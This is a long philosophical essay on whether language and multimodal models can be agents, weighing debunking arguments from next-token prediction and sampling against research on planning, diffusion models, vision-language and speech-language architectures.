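Keshet's appeal to a complete description of the model is a debunking argument, meaning an argument against attributing a mental state that relies on explaining the behaviour that suggested it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this kind. Some appeal to how developers trained the model, and others to how it works now.

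Some arguments claim that mental states aren't needed to explain what a model says. Others claim that the model can't have those states. Suppose a chatbot reports that it is in pain. Its training data contain many descriptions of pain, and these seem to explain the report without any actual pain. An argument of the second kind goes further and claims that the system's history or mechanism couldn't produce pain. For example, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

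Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues set two tests for a superfluity argument. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two.

Many debunking explanations don't compete with the explanations they are meant to replace. A neuroscientist might one day trace every signal that leads a woman to pick up her umbrella. Most people would still say she picked it up because she expected rain, since they would take the two explanations to describe the same event at different levels. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model must either say the same about neurons and people or explain why the cases differ.

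Explanations in terms of training often fail this test too. "Next-token prediction" covers many kinds of tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and an exercise in logic. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but not because they are prediction tasks.

The debunker's explanation usually seems better because it is simpler. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that it is simpler because it has almost no content. In a Sally-Anne test, a character leaves an object in one place, somebody moves it while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. If a model passes because it can track what other people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability. Explaining the pass by next-token prediction gives no reason to expect any particular result on other tests, because the model would also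 be predicting tokens if it failed. Sceptics sometimes predict that small changes to the test will make the model fail, but that prediction comes from the more specific hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, which could be true or false of a model that predicts the next token.

The sceptic can rightly say that fluent text is weaker evidence of a mind in a chatbot than in a person, because developers have optimised chatbots to produce the kind of text that people with minds produce. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede this about chatbots' reports of conscious experience, which the training data plausibly explain completely.

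The concession seems to apply more widely than they recognise. "I promise" and "I stand by what I said" are also common phrases in human writing, so they are little evidence of commitment when a model produces them. Solving an unfamiliar logic problem is different, because a model can't get the answer right just by sounding like somebody who has solved it. Debunking therefore works best against behaviour that consists only of saying the right sort of thing, which includes much of the apparent evidence for commitment-bearing agency.

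This fits the position that Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues adopt, which they call modest inflationism. They are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models on an undemanding account of these states, such as one that treats them as internal states with a certain content and the right causal role. They are more cautious about consciousness, and say that rational deliberation and moral agency, among other things, may also demand much more.

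That doesn't make Keshet's reason a good one. He accepts that people can act freely in a deterministic world, so he must accept that a person can own an action and do it for reasons even if it has a complete causal explanation. The mapping's completeness therefore can't rule out reasons and ownership in a language model. His contrast between statistical correlations and reasons assumes that the two exclude each other, but a learned correlation might be how a network responds to a reason, just as a pattern of firing neurons might be how a person does.

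Keshet's argument is stronger if he treats it as one of exclusion, where responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and a language model has none. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that anyone defending such an argument must show both that the condition is necessary and that the model fails it. They are pessimistic about both, because cognitive science is too young to settle what most mental states require and because it is hard to prove that a network lacks something. Against Bender and her colleagues, for example, they suggest that a model may well learn to represent what people want when developers train it on human preferences. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has done so, and a general description of the mechanism can't settle the question for either side.

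### From one token at a time to no planning

The chain rule guarantees that for any distribution over texts, including texts that took careful planning to write, some next-token predictor matches it, but training may not find that predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a deliberately simple problem to test whether it does.

The familiar worry about accumulating errors applies when a model continues from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead argue that training with teacher forcing, which always shows the model the true preceding tokens, can prevent it from learning to predict accurately. If they are right, software that checks the output and backtracks after mistakes would not help, because the model would not have learned a good plan for the software to recover.

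The task is to find a route through a star-shaped network of numbered points. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the route. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 21, and the paths are 7–12–40–88 and 7–63–5–21. The correct answer is 7, 63, 5, 21. A solver working forwards can't tell whether to go from 7 to 12 or to 63 without following each path to its end. Working backwards is easy, because only 5 leads to 21 and only 63 leads to 5.

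Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), and Mamba, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. They trained on up to 200,000 examples, until the models got every one right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, which is about 20% correct when there are five paths.

Teacher forcing explains this, because it gives the model the correct earlier points during training. When the model learns to predict 5 in the example, it already has 63 in its input, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 63. The same shortcut works for every later point. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from the choice between 12 and 63. That choice depends on several steps of computation, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, so the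 training signal gives almost no information about which step to fix. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

They checked the explanation in three ways:

- They gave the trained models a random first step. In nearly every setting, the models followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time, wherever it led.
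- They trained models to write the route backwards, from the goal to the start. This made the task far easier, and even models trained from scratch could now solve it.
- They hid the true answer during training by putting a meaningless token in place of each revealed point. Most models then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the whole task, including the first step.

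This result gives the sceptic some support, because an objective that is sufficient in principle can fail to teach a model to look ahead, even on an easy problem with plenty of data. Mamba failed too, so the transformer architecture isn't the cause. But the models that wrote the route backwards also learned by next-token prediction, so next-token predictors can solve the problem. They may not learn to when the hard decision comes first and the data reveal the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where an author may have to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page. They did not test this, and their models were small even by 2024 standards.

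Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result that counts against these arguments. It concerns tests that read the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, and flag the continuation if it breaks some rule that the training documents obey. A test's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than real ones. Cao and Vempala show that, for any small ε, minimising next-token loss with a large enough network produces a model against which no test below a given size and running time has an advantage above ε. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the document's length.

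The idea behind the proof is that any successful test is also a recipe for improving the model. Let q be the model's probability for a block of k tokens, let α be the test's advantage, and let d be 1 if the test flags the block and 0 if it doesn't. A better model is then

new probability ∝ q × e^(−αd)

so that flagged blocks become less likely. With a suitable choice of where the blocks begin, this lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/4k. A slightly larger network could build the test in and obtain that improvement. If the larger network, once trained, lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no test of the permitted size can have an advantage above ε. For a window of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. The developers never need to know what the tests are. Good continuations over k tokens come from reducing the loss on one.

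The theorem depends on assumptions that real language models don't clearly meet. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers. It assumes that training finds roughly the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which ordinary training methods can't guarantee. It also assumes that the opening text comes from the same distribution as the training data, but a user may type something quite unlike it. Although the network's size stays manageable, the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially with k.

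The assumption about training also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the graph experiment. Checking whether the written route reaches the goal is a simple test, so a network that minimised the loss over the whole distribution would pass it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks fitted their training examples but still guessed the first step on new graphs, so their loss on that distribution was far from minimal.

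Cao and Vempala also identify a case in which writing from left to right makes a task harder. Someone who wants to write a true sentence like "The prime factors of 49990139543 are..." can pick the primes first and multiply them to get the number. A model that receives the number first has to factor it, and for large enough numbers it will fail. A person who had to complete the sentence would have the same trouble, so this is a limit on computation rather than an inability to plan that is specific to models.

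A model might in theory match human text over a long stretch without planning, so researchers also have to examine its internal computations. Rhyming couplets are a good test case, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often find that no rhyming word fits. A model that continues "She felt a sudden sense of fright" might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". For the line to end naturally with "night", the earlier words have to lead up to it.

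Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features behind a model's verse and found that it had identified the rhyme and some candidate words before it began the new line. The researchers could also change how the poem continued by altering such features. This second result matters because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Where's the Plan?*, published in May 2026, therefore sets two standards. A position in the network is compatible with planning if researchers can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if swapping in the internal state from a poem with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

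Later work supports the finding in models other than Anthropic's. *What's the plan?* (January 2026) reports planning for rhymes in language models of various sizes, with a weaker effect in the smallest ones studied. Experiments that steered the models' internal states suggest that the models represent the planned rhyme family at the end of the first line and, in question answering, the planned answer at the end of the question. Models differ in which positions they use, but the general mechanism seems to be the same.

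Millière and Buckner describe a more demanding kind of planning, in which a system plays out several possible futures and compares them before acting. They see no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, but they cite work in which a transformer trained on chess looks several moves ahead, and other work that finds similar mechanisms in language models playing text-based games. Choosing a rhyme and writing towards it is less demanding, but it still refutes the claim that a system which emits one token at a time can't prepare for a later one. It also gives a text-only model a small degree of goal-directed agency, at least if the model writes a suitable new line when researchers change the rhyme it is heading for, though it has no bearing on whether the model owns the poem.

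### From sampling to no choice

Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice. If a coin flip determines whether a machine prints "yes" or "no", the machine hasn't chosen its answer. But an argument against agency must also show that randomness prevents choice, or give some other reason to think that no choice took place.

Greedy decoding separates these possibilities because it involves no randomness. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. It answers "yes" in about 60% of conversations at temperature 1 and in all of them with greedy decoding, though the network computes the same scores each time. Hardly anyone would accept that a user could bring a chatbot closer to agency by switching off sampling in its settings, but this would follow if sampling were what prevented choice. So if anything stops the model from choosing, it must also be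 present when nothing is random. Keshet, who accepts determinism, can agree with this.

Human brains are noisy as well. The same signal arriving at a synapse sometimes releases a neurotransmitter and sometimes doesn't. Suppose a woman likes tea and coffee about equally and can't stand cola. Noise in her brain might tip her towards tea this morning. Most people would still say that she chose tea, because her preferences narrowed the options to tea and coffee. If she had strongly preferred coffee, the noise would have made no difference. Randomness is compatible with choice when the person's preferences determine what it can affect.

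A model's probabilities limit how much the random draw can change its output. When one continuation has a probability of 0.999, the random seed almost never matters. When a model is writing towards a rhyme, many different draws can lead to the same last word. These examples don't show that the probabilities express preferences, but they do show that randomness can't settle the question, which depends on what produces the probabilities.

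A sceptic might object that noise in the brain belongs to the person, while a chatbot's random numbers come from a separate program. This is a fair objection about the network alone, but it is weaker against the complete system, which includes the decoding program just as a person includes her synapses. It doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's contrast between Sita and a model raises a more serious difficulty, because a model may randomly sample "yes" or "no" and then continue as though the answer had already been settled. People can also be torn on substantive questions, and noise may decide their answer. But a person can later remember what she decided, notice that she said the opposite last week, and either defend the change or withdraw it. The chatbot in Keshet's example about promises neither defends its change nor withdraws it.

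This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary chatbot takes a stand on promises, but sampling has little to do with it. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers also shift with the wording of the prompt, which counts against the models having stable beliefs. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the answer only for identical input. Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show that the model stood by them, since a pocket calculator is perfectly consistent without standing by its answers. Keshet needs the claim that nothing in the model carries a commitment from one occasion to the next, and he can defend it without mentioning randomness.

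### Which premises remain

Keshet's claims about what responsibility requires are unaffected, because they don't concern language models. His claim that a model owns nothing it produces also remains defensible for a text-only chatbot if he bases it on the missing link between one commitment and another, since neither the completeness of the mapping nor the use of sampling establishes the claim.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise that meaningful speech requires suitable intentions still stands. Their premise that a model has beliefs only about tokens is now a claim about what happens inside trained networks, and the evidence on that is mixed. Their thought experiment about English* also still stands, because it depends on what text alone could reveal about the world, not on the training objective.

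Evidence that models plan rhymes does little to weaken Shanahan's position, although Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote him as a spokesman for the "just next token" view. His caution rests mainly on a bare model's lack of contact with the world, which is a separate issue from whether it plans ahead.

Barandiaran and Almendros never infer anything from prediction or sampling, so objections to such inferences don't affect their argument. It is only as strong as its requirement that an agent produce or sustain itself.

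## What do vision-language models predict?

Keshet counts vision-language models among the systems that learn by next-token prediction and produce output by sampling, but this describes some of them much better than others. Many take images as input but predict only text. Others also generate images, either by predicting image codes one after another or by diffusion, which removes noise step by step. A few also generate text by diffusion, so they don't predict a next token.

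### An image encoder attached to a language model

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simple vision-language model called LLaVA by joining two existing networks, OpenAI's image encoder CLIP and the text-only chatbot Vicuna.

The encoder cuts a picture into square patches and computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each patch. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports the same number of image vectors for this model. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. Inside the encoder, every patch can attend to every other, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can carry information about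 the dog it belongs to.

A small network called an adapter converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. In the original LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix. The software then puts the 576 converted vectors in the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's question, and the language model processes them together.

For a picture V, a question Q and an answer made of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the training loss is

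loss = −Σ ln P(aᵢ | V, Q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the picture shows a dog, the question is "What is in the garden?" and the correct answer is "A dog". If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "dog" 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92 nats. The 576 image positions add nothing to this sum, because the model isn't trained to predict patches. Training still affects how the model uses the picture, since information from the picture helps raise the probability of "dog". *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes this loss as the standard one and proposes adding a term that directly trains how much attention the model gives to the image vectors.

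CLIP learned in a different way. Its developers gave it batches of pictures and captions and trained it to tell which caption went with which picture:

loss for picture i = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity score between the vectors of picture i and caption j. If the right caption scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the right caption gets a probability of 0.665, and the loss is 0.41. A corresponding loss covers the other direction, from captions to pictures. CLIP therefore chooses among whole captions and never predicts a next word. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's weights frozen, so next-token prediction shaped only the rest of the model. Other developers apply both kinds of training to the same weights. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, first learned with a CLIP-style objective, and then the whole model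 trained together on questions about pictures.

Some of LLaVA's training data was also written by a language model. In the first stage, its developers trained only the adapter, on 595,000 captioned pictures. In the second, they trained the adapter and the language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, nearly all written by GPT-4. This version of GPT-4 was text-only, and it received captions and the coordinates of objects but not the pictures. From captions about people packing luggage into a car, for instance, it wrote a question about what challenges the people faced, and an answer that refers to what "the image" shows. GPT-4 had itself learned from human text, so an objection to imitating human writing still applies to LLaVA, though indirectly.

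Many later models use the same design with fewer vectors per picture. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes pictures of 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors, and averaging reduces these to 256, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an adapter that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one.

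Engineers call these vectors "visual tokens", but they can take any value, whereas GPT-3's token embeddings come from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. CLIP's vectors also don't come from merging letters that often appear together, which affects Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from byte pair encoding. The encoder has learned to give pictures vectors close to those of their captions, so pictures of similar things tend to get similar vectors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that the language model receives only numbers, which leaves open whether pictures connect its words to anything.

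Keshet's argument needs less adjustment. He describes multimodal models as combining text processing with visual or auditory encoders, so he apparently has this design in mind. LLaVA's loss conditions on both the image (V) and the question, so, at least in the formula, the image only changes the network's input, as his extension requires.

### Pictures as words in a larger vocabulary

A model that only takes pictures as input can't generate them. Developers can add this ability by turning pictures into discrete codes and training the model to predict those codes as it predicts words. *JUICE* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Chameleon as a model of this kind, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses the same approach.

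A separate network, the image tokenizer, does the conversion. It computes a vector for each region of the picture and replaces that vector with the number of the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Another network turns a grid of codes back into pixels. Suppose the codebook has 8,192 entries and the grid is 32 by 32. A picture then becomes a sequence of 1,024 codes, and the loss has the same form as for text:

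loss = −Σ ln P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

where sᵢ may be a piece of a word or a code for a piece of a picture. A model that knew nothing and gave each code the same probability would have a loss of ln 8,192, or about 9.01 nats per code. To draw a picture, the software samples the codes one at a time.

One code per region loses detail, so some tokenizers use several. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a model, trained by Meta researchers, in which the first code roughly approximates the region's vector and the later codes correct the remaining error. The model predicts each region's codes in order before moving to the next region, with a cross-entropy loss.

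This design fits Keshet's description best. The model predicts the next token throughout, its output consists entirely of discrete tokens, and the software samples all of them. It has five of the seven features of a text-only model, but it isn't restricted to text, and its training data don't consist solely of human writing.

Predicting a picture in sequence is less natural than predicting a sentence, because people write and read words in order but a picture has no first region. The chain rule works in any order, so a model that generates pictures from the top left can in principle match any distribution over them. In practice, it may have to determine the shape of a roof before it has drawn the house. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that next-token training can fail when a hard decision comes before easy steps, and the same problem might arise with pictures. The problem comes from the order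 in which the picture is produced, and other ways of making pictures avoid it.

### Next tokens for text, diffusion for pictures

Transfusion (2024) and BAGEL (2025) each use one transformer to predict text token by token and to make pictures by diffusion. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models of this type from scratch and published the losses, which were the usual cross-entropy for text and flow matching, a form of diffusion training, for pictures.

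In flow matching, the algorithm takes the vectors z₀ of a real picture, draws random noise ε of the same size, and picks a random number t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. The network receives the mixture, t and any preceding text, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the picture, z₀ − ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

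image loss = average of ‖v(zₜ, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

Suppose one number in one of these vectors has a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The network receives 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct answer is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04. Tong and colleagues multiply the picture loss by 3 and add it to the text loss.

To make a picture, the software starts from noise and applies the network 25 times, each time moving all the vectors a short way in the predicted direction. In the example, 25 steps of 0.048 would move the value from −0.4 to 0.8. At the start, many pictures are compatible with the noise and the text, and the squared error is smallest when the network predicts their average. As the noise disappears, fewer pictures remain possible and the prediction becomes more specific. A separate decoder then converts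 the finished vectors into pixels.

Positions within a picture can attend to each other in both directions, unlike positions in a text, so no region comes first, and the roof and the house take shape together.

The randomness also enters at a different point, in the starting noise. The network computes no probabilities over possible patches, so it cannot sample a patch from them. With the same starting noise and text, the 25 steps produce the same picture. Training also uses random noise, contrary to Keshet's statement that sampling takes place only in use. But this hardly affects his argument, because the network still trains on real pictures with noise added, not pictures it has made. In that respect, the method resembles teacher forcing.

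A mixed model can also predict what will happen in a scene. Tong and colleagues trained theirs on video and on recordings of movement through a space. For the recordings, the model receives a view and an action written in words, and must produce the next view. They found that this ability came mostly from general training, such as on video, and much less from the movement recordings.

*Orca* (2026), a report from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model that predicts later video frames without producing pictures. Given one frame, the model learns to predict the vector that a frozen image encoder computes for the next frame. It also learns to predict a frame from a sentence describing a neighbouring event, and to answer questions about videos. Only question answering involves next-token prediction. In the other two tasks, the model predicts what comes next, or sometimes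 what came before, but it doesn't predict tokens.

### Diffusion for text as well

A diffusion language model writes without going from left to right. The commonest method, masked diffusion, hides a random fraction of the tokens in a real text and trains the network to recover them from the tokens still visible on both sides. If the fraction is t, the loss is

loss = (1/t) × Σ −ln P(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens

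Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the algorithm hides "cat", the second "the" and "mat". If the network gives these words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, their losses add up to 2.77 nats. The algorithm hid half the tokens, so it doubles this to 5.55. The average of this scaled loss over all fractions and choices of hidden tokens is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text. Lowering this average pushes the model towards the distribution of the training text, as next-token training does.

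BERT also learned to fill in hidden words, but a diffusion language model can start with every token hidden. It fills in some tokens, then uses those to fill in more until the text is complete. Li and colleagues list two models, MMaDA and Muddit, that do this for both text and image codes. These models lack only the fixed order of next-token prediction. They still compute probabilities over a fixed vocabulary and can sample from them.

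JUICE, a model built by Li and colleagues, also generates without using tokens. It uses frozen encoders trained by other developers to represent the picture and the text as continuous vectors, and applies flow matching to both. A small decoder then turns the finished text vectors into words, all at once. The picture and the text have separate noise levels, so the model can write a caption by keeping the picture clean and removing noise from the text, or illustrate a sentence by doing the reverse. It can also start with noise for both and generate them together.

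Li and colleagues tested the last option on mazes with more than one correct route. JUICE had to draw a route on the map and write out the matching moves. When it generated the two separately, both were correct and in agreement in only 54.6% of cases, because it often drew one correct route and described another. Generating the picture first raised this to 95.2%, and generating the text first raised it to 85.3%. Generating both together gave 93.7%, without anyone having to choose an order. In the two cases Li and colleagues examined step by step, whichever output settled later changed to match the other.

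This is a clear case of JUICE correcting part of its output in view of the rest while it generates. Keshet describes next-token training as involving no iterative self-correction, and a person might take that to be what separates a language model from somebody who thinks before speaking. JUICE corrects itself because it learned in training which pictures and texts go together, and nothing in the maze experiment suggests that it regards a mismatch as its own mistake.

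### How the designs compare

Li and colleagues also compared four ways of combining text and pictures, using 668-million-parameter networks trained on the same data. The table gives results for versions that used the same frozen encoder for text prompts. GenEval measures how often a generated picture has the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. CIDEr measures how closely the wording of a caption matches reference captions. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its picture.

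| How the model makes text | How it makes pictures | GenEval (%) | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Flow matching | 46.07 | 158.63 | 80.36 |
| Masked diffusion | Flow matching | 37.58 | 114.47 | 79.72 |
| Masked diffusion | Masked diffusion over codes | 43.35 | 89.52 | 71.59 |
| Flow matching (JUICE) | Flow matching | 48.41 | 88.80 | 80.20 |

Next-token prediction was far better at reproducing the wording of captions, but JUICE's captions matched the pictures about as well. This is only modest evidence about which design is best, because Li and colleagues trained each version once, designed one of the four themselves, and didn't include a model that predicts both words and image codes in sequence.

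Their explanation of the gap in wording matters more for the philosophical arguments. They suggest that a small error in a continuous text vector produces another vector with a similar meaning, so the words change more than the content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrasted Sita's different wordings of one belief with token sampling. If the explanation is right, JUICE's variations are more like Sita's wordings than like token sampling. This doesn't show that JUICE has a belief to express, because the picture already determines what a caption should be about. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's contrast depends on how a model produces text, so it can't serve as a general argument about every model that handles language.

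*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares mixed models trained on a total of one trillion tokens, with pictures added after a text-only phase of zero to 800 billion tokens. The longer this phase lasted, the worse the models did at most visual tasks. Models with a long text-only phase also directed less attention to the image and relied more on patterns they had learned from language. Attaching vision to a finished language model, as in LLaVA, may therefore make the model rely more on text than training on both from the start would.

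In another experiment, the same researchers held the amount of visual data fixed and added more text. The models generated better images, even without a text prompt. Learning to predict words had helped the network remove noise, so a diffusion objective for images doesn't isolate a mixed model's image generation from its language training.

Information about commercial models is uneven, but developers of models with downloadable weights often describe their designs, so much is known about Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 learned from mixed sequences of text, images and video, rather than having vision added to a text-only model. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing each position with every earlier one, so the term "transformer" only partly describes it.

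Outsiders often know little more about closed models than a general label. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* classes Google's Gemini with Llama 4 and K2.5 as "early fusion" models, meaning that vision is included from the beginning of training. Readers can't tell from this label whether a model that draws pictures does so with codes or with diffusion. A chatbot may also pass a request to a separate image generator, and then little can be learned about how the picture was made from the language model's own design. Anyone who uses next-token prediction to argue about a particular commercial product should first find out which of these methods it uses.

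### Which features hold, and what diffusion changes

The table applies the seven features to each design after pre-training. Later reinforcement learning can change the entries on sampling.

| Feature of a text-only model | Encoder and adapter | Image codes | Mixed | Diffusion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformer | Usually; partly in Qwen3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Next-token objective | For text; the encoder may learn by matching captions | For text and pictures | For text only | No |
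| 3. Human-written training data | In part; also pictures, and model-written text in LLaVA | In part; also pictures | In part; also pictures and video | In part; also pictures |
| 4. Discrete tokens | For text, not for pictures | Yes | For text, not for pictures | Yes with masked diffusion; in JUICE only after decoding |
| 5. Sampling only in use | Yes | Yes | Yes for text; picture training uses random noise | No; training uses random masks or noise |
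| 6. Text-only input | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Fixed weights in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can use the diffusion column to test what the arguments rely on. Suppose a next-token model and a masked diffusion model have both learned the distribution of the same texts perfectly. They would write the same sentences equally often. Anyone who thinks the next-token model can't be an agent because it writes from left to right must accept that this objection doesn't apply to the diffusion model, even though the two models' writing is indistinguishable.

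One could reply that the process matters, because somebody who drafts a letter and revises it may be thinking in a way that somebody who blurts out one word after another isn't. That is reasonable, but it is an objection to the lack of revision, and a next-token model can also write a draft and then a better one. Whether such intermediate text amounts to deliberation is a separate question from the order in which the tokens appear.

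An objection to fitting the statistics of existing data applies to all four designs, because training with cross-entropy on the next token, cross-entropy on hidden tokens or the squared error of flow matching brings a model's output closer to the distribution of its training examples. A pure diffusion model falls outside Keshet's stated scope, but a learned probabilistic mapping describes JUICE as completely as it describes GPT-3. He could therefore drop the reference to next tokens without weakening his argument. Doing so would not strengthen it much, because his appeal to a complete description is no stronger for diffusion.

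Barandiaran and Almendros would not have to revise their argument. Shanahan would have to replace "likely next words" with "likely texts and pictures", but his concern about checking words against a shared world would stay the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to revise more. They accept at most that a model intends to predict tokens, and JUICE has no tokens to predict until its decoder runs. They would have to argue that JUICE can only have beliefs about which vectors go together, and then show that such beliefs can't amount to concepts of the things in the pictures.

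The kind of existing data also matters. The captions LLaVA learned from record what people said about photographs, so a model that fits them imitates people's descriptions. Orca's video collection includes footage of natural motion and of robots at work. People chose where to point the camera, but they didn't decide how a dropped cup falls. The claim that a model only reproduces patterns in how people talk is therefore wrong about a model that predicts the next frame of such a video. The broader objection that the model only reproduces patterns in recordings still applies.

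## What do speech-language models predict?

A product that talks doesn't have to contain a speech-language model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Arguments about text-only models apply unchanged to the language model in this chain, since it never receives or produces sound. If Keshet is right that a language model doesn't own what it writes, it still doesn't own the text when another model reads it aloud.

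A chain of this kind is slow, and it discards much of what a voice conveys. "I'm fine" has the same transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical delay at several seconds, whereas people in conversation answer after 0.23 seconds on average. People also talk over each other for 10 to 20% of the time they spend speaking, which a system of separate turns can't represent. To avoid these problems, the French laboratory Kyutai built Moshi, a model that takes in and produces sound.

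### How sound becomes tokens

Moshi uses audio recorded as 24,000 numbers per second. A separate network, called a codec, compresses these numbers into codes and can turn codes back into sound.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of code. Content codes, which they call semantic tokens, come from networks that learned from speech without transcripts. They correspond closely to the words spoken but contain too little detail to rebuild the recording well. Acoustic codes come from a codec trained to rebuild recordings accurately, so they also carry the voice, its tone and any background noise. The word "semantic" is misleading. Défossez and colleagues tested the content codes of their codec, Mimi, by measuring how well they distinguish speech sounds, which a code can do without representing what words mean.

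Mimi divides sound into steps of 80 milliseconds, so there are 12.5 steps in a second. For each step it computes a vector and replaces it with eight codes, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each code takes 11 bits:

12.5 steps × 8 codes = 100 codes per second

100 codes × 11 bits = 1,100 bits per second

One of the eight codes is a content code, which Défossez and colleagues trained to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech network. The other seven are acoustic codes, and each one after the first corrects the error left by those before it. If one number in the vector is 0.83 and the closest entry in the first acoustic codebook is 1, the error is −0.17. An entry of −0.2 in the next codebook then brings the total to 0.8. Real codebooks do this with whole vectors.

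Speech is therefore a much longer sequence than text. A second of spoken English takes only three or four text tokens, compared with 100 codes, and five minutes takes 30,000 codes. Treating each combination of eight codes as a single token would require a vocabulary of 2⁸⁸ entries, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Moshi instead has a large transformer that runs once per step and a small one that predicts the codes within the step, one after another. For codes c₁ to c₈, leaving out the text that Moshi also predicts,

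P(step | past) = P(c₁ | past) × P(c₂ | past, c₁) × … × P(c₈ | past, c₁ … c₇)

This is the chain rule again, with the same loss as for text. In Moshi's training, the acoustic codes lag a step or two behind the content code because Défossez and colleagues found that this delay made the speech more stable. The model still learns to predict every code as a next token.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that text tokens are based on how often letter combinations occur, not on what they mean. The objection applies at least as well to speech codes. Mimi, for example, divides audio into steps of fixed length, so a step can begin in the middle of a vowel.

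### Four ways to produce speech

The oldest of these designs uses no text. Meta's GSLM (2021) turned speech into content codes and learned to continue the sequence. Google's AudioLM (2022) predicted content codes first and then acoustic codes, which let it continue a recording for dozens of seconds in the same voice. Models trained on speech alone pick up vocabulary and grammar, but Défossez and colleagues describe their factual knowledge and reasoning as "poor-to-nonexistent". Keshet could apply his argument to these models by replacing "human-written text" with "recorded human speech", because the argument depends on the model fitting patterns in what people have produced.

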